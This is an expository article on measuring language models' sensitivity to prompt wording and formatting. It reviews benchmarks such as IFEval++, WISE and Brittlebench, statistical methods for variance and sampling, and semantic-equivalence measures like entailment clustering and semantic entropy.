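GPT-5 had the smallest relative drop, losing 18.3% of its original score, and Qwen3-0.6B had the largest, losing 61.8%. The difference is smaller in percentage points: GPT-5 lost about 17.5 and Qwen3-0.6B about 36.

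Rephrasing reduced performance the least of the three types, and it is the only one that is strictly a perturbation, because it changes neither the requirement nor the number of requirements. "At least 400 words" and "around 450", for example, are different requirements, since a 900-word blog post satisfies only the first. A model that passes only the first prompt has met an easy requirement and missed a harder one, which isn't evidence that it is sensitive to wording.

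The size of the drop also depends on the constraint. When the constraint was to include a title, six leading models on average passed 99.1% of individual prompts and passed all ten versions in 96.0% of cases. When it was to answer entirely in capitals, they passed 79.7% of individual prompts and all ten versions in 38.7% of cases, though only 25 cases have that constraint.

Some models rank differently when all ten versions count. Gemma 3 27B is 17th among the open models on the original prompts and 7th on IFEval++. Dong and colleagues conclude that reliability is a separate property from accuracy. The change is somewhat smaller than it looks from the ranks, because the open models ranked second to eighth on IFEval++ are within 2.2 points of each other. With 541 cases, the standard error of a single score is about 2 points.

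### How much of the drop comes from counting

Passing ten prompts is harder than passing one, even for a model unaffected by how a prompt is worded. If GPT-5 passed each version with probability 0.959 and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten with probability 0.959¹⁰, or about 66%. Its actual score of 78.4% is higher, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain cases.

If GPT-5 passed an average of 95.9% of cases per version, its reliable@10 could be anywhere from 59%, if no case failed in more than one version, to 95.9%, if the same cases failed in all ten. So its reliable@10 of 78.4% doesn't show that it does worse on the average variant than on the original.

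A model with no sensitivity to wording could get almost exactly GPT-5's scores. If it always passed 73% of the cases and passed each version of the other 27% with probability 0.85, it would pass 96% of single prompts and get all ten versions right in 78% of cases.

### Repeated runs as a baseline

To measure how much the variants lower a score, a tester needs to know how far it would fall without them. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers to medical exam questions 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased one sentence. Without the second figure, the first could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias. When the test is of paraphrasing itself, the natural baseline is to run the unchanged prompt repeatedly.

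Dong and colleagues ran each original prompt ten times on four open models and computed pass^10, the share of prompts that passed every time.

| Model | Original prompt, once | Original prompt, all ten runs | All ten versions, once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6 | 71.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 67.0 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.0 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

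For the three Qwen models, more than half of the drop appears even when the prompt never changes. For Llama, the share is a little under a third.

This comparison is imperfect because the two kinds of run used different settings. The repeated runs used a temperature of 1, which leaves a lot of randomness in the choice of words. The ten versions used greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, so repeating a prompt should show no drop. But if two continuations are almost equally likely, a trivial edit to the prompt can change which one the model picks, and the result looks like sensitivity to wording. In a product that uses random decoding, the same case would sometimes fail without any edit.

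IFEval++ provides little evidence that rephrasing a prompt does more harm than running it again. Adding three rephrasings lowered Llama's score from 92.1% to 88.9% and Qwen3-8B's from 87.6% to 79.5%. Running the unchanged prompt ten times lowered the scores further, to 85.6% and 71.0%. This doesn't prove that rephrasing has no effect, because the repeated runs were more numerous (ten rather than four) and used the higher temperature.

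Failures also cluster when the wording stays the same. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks using software tools) attempted each task five times. It passed 19.3% of runs and got all five right on 13.8% of tasks. If the runs had been independent, it would have got all five right on about 0.03% of tasks. GPT-5's clustering is therefore to be expected in a test that mixes easy and hard cases.

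A fairer experiment would run every wording several times with the same settings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate measures for the two things that reliable@k combines. If p is the share of runs in which a model passes a task, its consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the model always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. Prompt robustness is accuracy on paraphrased prompts divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Because this uses average accuracy, it doesn't automatically fall with more paraphrases.

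Average accuracy on IFEval seems robust to at least one kind of rewriting. In *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), GPT-4o-mini rewrote the IFEval prompts to separate the task from a list of constraints, and the tested model's task-level pass rate went from 74.4% to 73.5%, a ratio of 0.99. However, an average can hide cases that flip in opposite directions. McNemar's test is useful here because it compares the number of cases that go from pass to fail with the number that go from fail to pass. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to tasks that an agent solves on every run under one setting but not under another.

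Many failures on IFEval++ are also easy to avoid by trying again. When Dong and colleagues sampled three answers to each version and passed it if any met the constraints, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both beat Llama's single-answer score of 71.0%. A developer could do the same for format constraints by checking several answers with a verifier and returning one that passes.

### Twelve ways to ask for eight words

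WISE (Wording Invariance and Sensitivity Evaluation) avoids the problem of changed requirements. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short factual tasks, such as naming the largest planet, and gave each a target of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They then stated the target in different ways and ran each combination three times on up to 13 models. The verifier counts each space-separated string in the answer, so an opening like "Here is the answer:" adds four words to the count.

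Two Gemini models gave answers of about three words regardless of the target word count, possibly because of a fault in how the outputs were collected, so the main results exclude them. The table shows the percentage of answers with exactly the right number of words, for each wording and for the plain form, "Answer using exactly 8 words". The rows with 54.9 in the second column cover nine models, and the rest cover eleven. The differences are calculated from unrounded rates.

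| Wording, for a target of 8 words | Plain form | This wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly 8 words | 49.5 | 50.1 | +0.7 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly 8 words | 49.5 | 46.9 | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly 8 words | 54.9 | 48.2 | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than 8 words | 49.5 | 40.8 | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than 8 words | 49.5 | 39.0 | −10.4 |
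| Your answer should have no length other than 8 words | 49.2 | 36.9 | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of 8 words | 49.2 | 34.0 | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8 | 54.9 | 36.7 | −18.2 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than 8 | 49.5 | 28.9 | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from 8 | 49.2 | 25.2 | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except 8 | 49.2 | 18.7 | −30.5 |

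All of these drops except the 2.6-point one are too large to be due to chance. Zhan and colleagues ran the plain form twice on the same eleven models and got 49.5% and 49.2%, so WISE has a baseline for run-to-run variation, which IFEval++ mostly lacks.

Zhan and colleagues compared four wordings on nine models to test whether trouble with negative instructions explains the lower compliance. Compliance was 54.9% for the plain form, 48.2% for the longer positive form, 36.7% for the positive form with the number at the end, and 33.8% for "Avoid using any number of words other than 8". Putting the number at the end therefore lowered compliance almost as much as the "avoid" wording, without any negation. The double negative "Do not fail to answer" did not lower compliance.

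The four worst wordings in the table are also the only ones that end in a bare number, while all the others keep "8 words" together as a phrase. Models may follow a familiar phrase more reliably than a number whose unit came earlier in the sentence. Zhan and colleagues didn't test this separately, and a pattern found after seeing the results can be a coincidence, but testing it would take little effort.

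The models behind these averages differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 54.7% on the plain form to 4.7% on "Avoid using any number of words other than". Asked for five words on the largest planet, it correctly answered the plain form with "Jupiter is the largest planet." With the "avoid" wording, it added "here" at the end and failed. Claude Opus 4.8's score hardly changed with that wording, but it fell from 80.7% to 35.7% when the number came at the end of a positively worded sentence.

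### Mean, worst form and wording gap

WISE summarises a set of wordings with three numbers. If C_f is the compliance rate for wording f, then

- the mean is the average of C_f over all the wordings
- the worst-form score is the lowest C_f
- the wording gap is the highest C_f minus the lowest

For the six wordings in the original experiment, the mean is 42.5%, the worst-form score 28.9% and the gap 21.2 points.

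A worst-form score is more lenient than reliable@k. Suppose a model is given ten tasks, each in two wordings, and fails tasks 1 and 2 in one wording and tasks 3 and 4 in the other. It scores 80% on each wording, so its worst-form score is 80%. But it passes both wordings on only six tasks, so its reliable@2 is 60%. The worst-form score is better for a developer who will pick one wording and keep it, while reliable@k is better for a product whose users phrase requests differently.

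Both measures depend on which wordings the tester includes. Adding a wording can lower the worst-form score and widen the gap, but it can never raise the score or narrow the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 78.3% and 82.3% on the original six wordings, a gap that chance alone could produce with 300 answers per wording. In the second experiment, which included "Use no word count except", its worst-form score was 24.0%. Zhan and colleagues therefore present WISE as a way to report results for a stated list of wordings, and advise against using it as a universal leaderboard of worst-form scores.

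### Changes in the ranking of models

"Use no word count except" also changes the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 drops from first place to fifth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 moves into first, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rises from seventh to third. Among pairs of models that don't tie, 24.1% reverse their order relative to the plain form, compared with between 7.4% and 18.5% for the other four wordings in that experiment.

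Some reversals would happen without any change in wording, because several models have nearly equal scores. Between the two runs of the plain form, 5 of the 55 pairs (about 9%) changed order. A rerun alone might therefore produce the 7.4% for "Avoid exceeding or falling short of", but 24.1% is well above that level.

Rankings can also shift on open-ended tasks. In *AlienBench*, where models invent alien creatures, the rankings under five rewordings of the prompt correlated with the original ranking at between 0.66 and 0.97.

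### Whether readers understand the wordings alike

A model could reasonably interpret "Use no word count except 8" differently from "Answer using exactly 8 words" if people do. Five annotators therefore judged whether each of six wordings required exactly the stated number of words, at each of four target word counts. They said yes in 113 of 120 judgments, and at least 90% of the time for every wording.

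The best evidence comes from the wording "Your answer should have no length other than 8 words". All five annotators interpreted it the same way as the plain form at every target length, yet the models' compliance was 12.2 points lower.

Agreement among the annotators was only 0.54, measured with a version of kappa for several graders. The kappa paradox is again part of the reason, since nearly all the verdicts were yes. The check is small and covers only the plain form and five "avoid" or "exclude" wordings. It doesn't include the positive form with the number at the end, though that form seems hard to misread.

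### Keywords, ranges and JSON

Zhan and colleagues repeated the test on six models with three other requirements. They wrote each requirement in a plain version, a "do not" version and an "avoid" version.

| Requirement | Plain | "Do not" | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a given keyword exactly once | 77.4 | 55.3 | 44.3 |
| Answer in 8 to 12 words | 89.4 | 85.8 | 80.6 |
| Output only JSON with the requested fields | 13.1 | 16.1 | 20.6 |

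With keywords, the models mostly failed by leaving the word out, as if they had been told to avoid it. The effect was much smaller for the range of 8 to 12 words, where a small miscount doesn't matter.

In the JSON results, by contrast, the "avoid" wording does best. Zhan and colleagues take this as a sign that no type of wording is always harmful. Their broader point is sound, but the improvement comes entirely from GPT-4o mini, which rose from 7.0% on the plain form to 55.0% on the "avoid" form. The average of the other five models fell slightly, from 14.3% to 13.7%. Two of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored zero on every wording. In a sample answer, Haiku wrote suitable JSON but put it inside a Markdown code block, which the verifier rejects, although IFEval's own JSON constraint allows it. The test therefore mostly measures whether a model leaves out the code block.

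### Unnatural wordings and missing reasoning

Hardly anyone would write "Use no word count except 8", so a model's failure on it may never affect a real user. WISE's most striking figures, including the 24.1% of reversed pairs, come from this wording. Annotators rated how natural each wording was, but the paper reports only how well they agreed, not their ratings.

Selecting the wordings more strictly can make the effect disappear, at least on other tasks. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests how models make decisions, such as which of two things to deal with first. Its paraphrase check excluded any rewording that either of two judges found unnatural, changed in meaning or barely different from the original. On the 262 prompts that remained, with four runs each, none of the four models showed a reliable shift. A small disturbance is less likely to change a choice between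 two options than to make a response miss an exact word count.

The objection also doesn't apply to all of WISE. "Do not use more or fewer than 8 words" is normal phrasing, and it lowered compliance by 10.4 points. "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly 8" is a little stiff but could easily appear in a system prompt, and it lowered compliance by 18.2 points.

A more serious concern is that GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off and a limit of 120 tokens per answer. A model that reasons first can draft a sentence, count the words and fix it. Without reasoning, it has to get the count right on the first attempt, which probably explains why even the plain form worked only about half the time. Small changes in the prompt can affect the result more when the model is already unreliable at hitting the count.

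Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern on IFEval++. More reasoning usually raised reliable@10, especially for GPT-5-mini, though it lowered it for Qwen3-32B. On the word-count constraints, GPT-5 passed 96.0% of individual prompts and all ten versions in 88.0% of cases. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, passed 85.2% of individual prompts but all ten versions in 48.0% of cases. The two models differ in more than reasoning, however, and most of these word limits are looser than WISE's exact targets.

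WISE's gaps are therefore probably larger than users of reasoning models would see. They matter more for products that need fast, cheap answers, such as the form fields and interface text that Zhan and colleagues have in mind. Retesting GPT-5.5 with reasoning on would take only 300 answers per wording.

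## Typos, padding and paraphrases in Brittlebench

IFEval++ and WISE reword a prompt's constraints, but models can also react to formatting changes that leave every word in place. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced FormatSpread, which varies the separators, spacing and capital letters in a prompt. On one classification task, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.3% when colons followed the labels "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Most effects were much smaller, with a median gap of 7.5 points between the best and worst of ten formats per task. Sclar and colleagues recommended reporting the range of scores across formats instead of the score for a single format.

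Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, similarly tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks. The ranking of the models often depended on the wording. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 74% with its best wording but averaged 17% across all wordings. They concluded that the right way to summarize scores depends on the purpose. A developer building one fixed instruction into a product can look for the best wording, while a company releasing a general model should report the average.

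Some of these changes do not affect newer models. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 got about 98% of 1,037 law-school admission questions right, whether they had no system prompt, an expert persona or a restricted answer format. Scores that high leave little room for variation, but the smaller models in the study showed no significant difference either. The review *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but can still be sensitive to phrasing, output format or the available tools.

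### Fifteen ways to disturb a question

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, tested newer models on a wider range of changes. All its questions come from existing benchmarks, to which it applies 15 perturbations in four groups.

| Group | Perturbations |
|---|---|
| Word-level noise | Typos; deleted stopwords (such as "of"); spaces around punctuation; random runs of spaces; merged words; split words |
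| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Augmentation | A persona; an emotional phrase; an explanatory paraphrase |
| Paraphrase | New vocabulary; new sentence structure; free rewording |

Some of the noise in Brittlebench is heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typo, a rate few people would reach even when typing carelessly, and each character has a 10% chance of being followed by one to ten spaces.

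Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU (57 academic subjects), GPQA (graduate-level science), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The other two are HumanEval (coding) and GSM8K (school maths problems). The main comparison covers GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, three Qwen3 models and three Llama models, all of which now have successors.

### Checking that the meaning survives

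Romanou and colleagues define a perturbation as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. They focused most on the four riskiest perturbations: typos, deleted stopwords, merged words and split words. They used GPT-5 to compare 2,400 perturbed questions with the originals, and all but five passed (99.8%). In those five, the noise had damaged something essential, for example by splitting up "greater than" or deleting a word that related two quantities.

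Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. This fits poorly with the 99.8%. If GPT-5 also approved nearly every question in this smaller sample, most of the disagreements must be questions that it passed and the experts failed. The true share of damaged questions could then be around 6%, enough to explain a drop of a few points.

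### Splitting the variance

A model's score can vary because some questions are harder than others or because the same question gets different results under different prompts. Brittlebench separates the two. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let pᵢ be the share of prompt variants under which the model gets question i right, and p̄ the average of pᵢ over all questions. A list of ones and zeros with mean p̄ has variance p̄(1 − p̄), and this splits into two parts:

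p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part measures item difficulty, and is zero if the model does equally well on every question. The second measures prompt sensitivity, and comes only from questions that the model gets right under some variants and wrong under others. The equation holds because the first part equals the average of pᵢ² minus p̄², and the second equals p̄ minus the average of pᵢ². Adding them cancels the average of pᵢ² and leaves p̄ − p̄².

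Take three questions under four variants each:

| Question | Results | pᵢ | Item part: (pᵢ − 0.5)² | Prompt part: pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The total variance is 0.25, and the prompt part is a third of it. Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. For a model tested on several benchmarks, they divide the sum of the prompt parts by the sum of the total variances.

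Prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. This brittleness score is a share of variance, not of answers, so it can be high even when few answers change. Suppose a model always gets 99 of 100 questions right and gets the last one right under half the prompt variants. Its brittleness score is about 50%, because there is hardly any other variance. A second model always gets 40 questions right, always gets 40 wrong, and gets the other 20 right under half the variants. It has twenty times as many unstable questions but a brittleness score of only 20%.

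Guessing also raises the score. MMLU and GPQA had the largest prompt shares, at over half. Romanou and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models have largely mastered both benchmarks and now differ mainly in robustness. I'm wary of that interpretation for GPQA.

 

GPQA's questions are very hard for the smaller models, and a model that is guessing will often switch between right and wrong answers when the prompt changes.

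Question C's results could also come from chance. Brittlebench ran each variant only once, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a noise floor can't be calculated from single runs. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the part attributed to the prompt as an upper bound. Claude Opus 4.5 ran at temperature zero, which should keep the problem small for that model.

### Noise and paraphrase

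This table shows each model's accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and the largest drop, in percentage points, that any perturbation in each group caused. The prompts contained no worked examples.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level noise | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.64 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 73.97 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
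| Qwen3 32B | 81.53 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.50 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.71 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.41 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.67 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.48 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

The table gives only the worst result in each group, so it overstates the typical effect. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points from random runs of spaces, 4.28 from typos and only 0.19 from spaces around punctuation. Its average loss over the six kinds of noise was 3.2 points. Padding with quotation marks lowered its score by 1.87 points, but padding with spaces or line breaks raised it slightly, so the three kinds of padding did not lower its score on average.

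GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and its original accuracy was lower than Qwen3 4B's, so these results are weak evidence of how it performs at its usual settings. A persona lowered its score by 4 points here, while an expert persona made no difference to its LSAT score.

Brittlebench reports a drop of up to about 21%. The result closest to that figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, whose score fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. With worked examples in the prompt, the same padding brought the score down to 10.7%. The grading program accepts only a letter inside a particular tag. Random guessing would score about 25% on four-option questions, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer.

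Unreadable answers may also explain part of Claude's losses. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues left out questions for which the program couldn't extract an answer. On the remaining questions, typos, deleted stopwords and extra spaces lowered Claude's accuracy by 2.79 points, from 92.00% to 89.21%, compared with an average of 5.1 points for the same three perturbations in the main results. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Asking Claude to reason step by step reduced the drop only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues more broadly that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from grading.

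Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and they raised the accuracy of the two Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by turning awkward phrasing into standard language. But in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), most models lost accuracy on generated paraphrases. Brittlebench's estimates are imprecise because they average only six benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrase drop runs from 0.69 to 12.35 points.

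On HumanEval, word-level noise lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the noise into their code, for example writing "numbe r" where the program needed "number". HumanEval prompts contain the beginning of the function the model must complete, so noise there can damage the code itself, and it is doubtful that the perturbation preserved the task.

### Changes in the ranking

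A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting even those where only two adjacent models swapped places. One such swap gives a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the original order. The average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, which is equivalent to between one and two swaps. For padding with line breaks it was 0.63, roughly equivalent to one model falling three places.

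Some of these changes would probably happen if the original prompts were simply rerun, as they did in WISE. Six models make 15 pairs. If each pair independently had a 5% chance of changing order between runs, at least one would change 54% of the time. The 63% is therefore hard to interpret without repeated runs of the original prompts, but the low correlations for line breaks and quotation marks are better evidence of a real effect.

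### Estimating many prompts from a few answers

Testing 100 prompt templates on every question costs 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which tests a small share of the combinations and estimates the rest:

1. Pick one of the templates that has had the fewest tests so far, and pair it with one of the least-used questions that it hasn't yet been tested on. Repeat until the budget runs out.
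2. Fit a statistical model to the results. In the simplest version, the probability that template i gets question j right is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)), where θᵢ is how well the template works and βⱼ is how hard the question is.
3. Estimate each template's score by combining its actual results with the model's predictions for the questions it skipped.
4. Sort the estimated scores and read off the median, the 5th percentile or any other point.

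The chance of a correct answer is 73% if θᵢ exceeds βⱼ by 1 and 27% if θᵢ falls short by 1. The formula comes from educational testing, where θ stands for a student's ability.

An MMLU subject has about 250 questions, so 100 templates make about 25,000 combinations. With 200 tests, each template gets two questions, and its raw score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. PromptEval does better because it uses the other templates' results to estimate how hard those two questions are. Versions that also used features of the templates, such as their punctuation, could estimate the median accurately from 200 tests, but needed more tests to estimate the extremes. On MMLU, PromptEval produced accurate estimates across the 100 templates with as many tests as two ordinary evaluations.

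Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve and the 5th as what a user who knows nothing about prompting would get. The upper end is relevant to the museum's system prompt, since the museum can choose it, but the lower end is relevant to visitors' questions because the museum can't control how they are worded.

PromptEval's formula assumes that a better template improves the odds on every question. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found that a template is rarely the best or worst for all examples, and that the interaction between template and example accounts for 54% of the variability on individual examples. PromptEval can still estimate a template's overall score well, because errors on individual questions partly cancel out, but it is less suited to finding which questions a template fails on.

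Averaging across subjects can also hide sensitivity. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 15 open models on MMLU and found that the gap between the best and worst templates was typically around 10 points within a subject. When they averaged over all 57 subjects, the gap was small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template.

### How many variants are enough

For an average score, extra questions usually help more than extra variants. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) gives a formula for n questions with k answers each:

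variance of the average = (μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n

Here μ is the average chance of a correct answer and σ² is how much that chance varies between questions. The formula is for repeated runs, but it also works if the tester draws a new wording at random for every answer. With the values from the three-question example, μ is 0.5, σ² is 0.167 and the first numerator is 0.083. A test of 300 questions with one wording each has a standard error of 2.9 points. Using four wordings per question reduces it to 2.5 points, while using 600 questions with one wording each reduces it to 2.0 points and requires half as many answers.

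This works only if different questions get different wordings. If a tester uses one template throughout, adding more questions doesn't remove that template's advantage or disadvantage. Mizrahi and colleagues used the cheaper approach for OpenAI's models, drawing a random paraphrase for each question and repeating the procedure 20 times.

Estimating worst-case performance takes many more variants. The chance that k random wordings include at least one from the worst 5% is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% for 10 wordings, 64% for 20 and 95% for 59. Sclar and colleagues estimated that testing 20 formats instead of 10 would widen the gap between best and worst by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many variants were tested.

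Testers can't easily save effort by predicting which wordings will fail. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) tested such predictions on 11,469 questions with nine rewordings each. On the trivia questions, models' judgments of whether they could answer a prompt were right only about half the time, and a trained classifier reached 66%.

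The choice of variants matters as much as their number. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method, since otherwise the results mix prompt sensitivity with the effects of other changes. Automatic paraphrases don't always meet that standard. Mizrahi and colleagues rejected 10% of theirs on one benchmark and about 16% on another. Leaving the bad ones in barely affected the ranking of models, but a single bad paraphrase can determine a worst-case score.

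The tester still has to decide which valid variants to include, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls this a substantive decision rather than a technical one. The museum could reasonably include lower-case questions with a typo or two and leave out prompts wrapped in ten quotation marks. Someone testing a program that assembles prompts automatically might do the reverse, since such programs often add stray quotation marks but rarely make typos.

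## Whether two answers mean the same, and the Flaw or Artifact study

Most of Brittlebench's questions have a letter as the answer, so a program can tell whether a reworded prompt changed it. The museum's guide, however, answers in sentences. If one visitor reads that the Moon's gravity pulls on the sea and another reads that the sea rises because the Moon attracts it, both have the same explanation in different words. But "You can walk to the island at high tide" and "You can not walk to the island at high tide" differ by only one word, and following the wrong one could be fatal. A tester therefore needs a measure of semantic equivalence, which is whether two answers mean the same thing, however they are worded.

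### What has to stay the same

Two answers to a factual question are equivalent if they answer it with the same claim, even if their supporting details differ. The standard for advice is stricter, because the recommendation and any condition that would change what a sensible person does must both stay the same. If a visitor asks whether it's safe to walk to the island this afternoon, "Yes" and "Yes, if you're back by three" give the same verdict but aren't equivalent, because only the second tells the visitor when to be back.

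Creative answers can differ freely as long as each one is good and meets the constraints. Two visitors who ask for a limerick about a crab can get entirely different poems, so the tester should grade each limerick separately instead of measuring whether they mean the same.

### Matching words and comparing embeddings

The simplest method is to compare strings of text. Exact matching accepts only identical answers, while word-level F1 gives partial credit. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. In an example from *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), "The early Polish state" scores 0% against "Poland", although they mean the same thing in context. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues note that "Fifty years" scores only 50% against "50 years". By contrast, the two sentences about the island score 18/19, or 95%.

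Embeddings handle synonyms better. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows. This takes little compute, since ten answers need only ten runs of the model, whereas comparing every pair directly needs at least 45. But Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* that developers train these models to recognise similarity, and two things can be similar without meaning the same. The model also encodes each text separately, so it has no information about how the two relate.

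Low similarity is also hard to interpret. *Robusto-2* (2026), a benchmark that compares people and models on autonomous driving, notes that two answers can score low because they contradict each other or because they are about different things. It therefore uses a judge model in two steps, first to check whether the answers are comparable and only then to check whether they agree.

### Entailment in both directions

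One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers that entail each other can count as equivalent. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this test to find questions on which a model gives arbitrary answers:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster. Compare each later answer with the first member of every existing cluster, and add it to a cluster if the two entail each other. Otherwise, start a new cluster.
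3. Calculate the entropy of the clusters, which is low when most answers share one meaning and high when they are spread over many.

In the simpler, "discrete" version, the formula is

SE = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in cluster c. The main version weights answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them, but the discrete one performed about as well and works for models that don't reveal their probabilities. The entailment test also has to include the question. "Paris" on its own makes no claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence.

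Farquhar and colleagues tested whether high entropy predicts wrong answers. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Ordinary entropy, which treats each different wording as a different answer, averaged 0.691.

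The main difficulty is deciding how much detail counts. Asked when BSkyB's digital service launched, the model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This puts "1998" and "1 October 1998" together, but the clusters can now depend on the order of the answers. "1998" also matches "3 May 1998", and the two full dates contradict each other. All three answers end up in one cluster if "1998" comes first, but in two if a full date comes first.

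### Ten answers in three clusters

The same method works when the ten answers come from ten wordings of a question. Suppose the museum asks in ten different ways what causes the tides. Seven answers give the Moon's gravity, two give the gravity of the Moon and the Sun, and one gives the wind. The strict rule sorts these into clusters of 7, 2 and 1, because the answer that includes the Sun entails the Moon-only answer, but the Moon-only answer doesn't entail the one with the Sun.

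Ten answers make 45 pairs. The cluster of seven contains 21 matching pairs and the cluster of two contains one, so pairwise agreement is 22/45, or 49%. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Here it ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning.

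The looser rule merges the first two clusters. Agreement then rises to 36/45, or 80%, and entropy falls to 0.33, though the answers haven't changed. A consistency score therefore means little unless the tester states how much detail two answers had to share to count as the same.

The two measures can also rank two models' consistency in opposite orders. A model whose answers split evenly between two meanings has a pairwise agreement of 20/45 (44%) and an entropy of 0.69. It looks less consistent than the museum's model by agreement but more consistent by entropy, because entropy gives more weight to rare extra meanings.

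### Consistently wrong

Neither measure uses the correct answer. If the guide blames the wind all ten times, it gets 100% agreement and zero entropy. Measures for judge models don't use the correct answer either. *JudgeSense* (2026) deliberately gives a perfect stability score to a judge that makes the same mistakes under both phrasings of its instructions.

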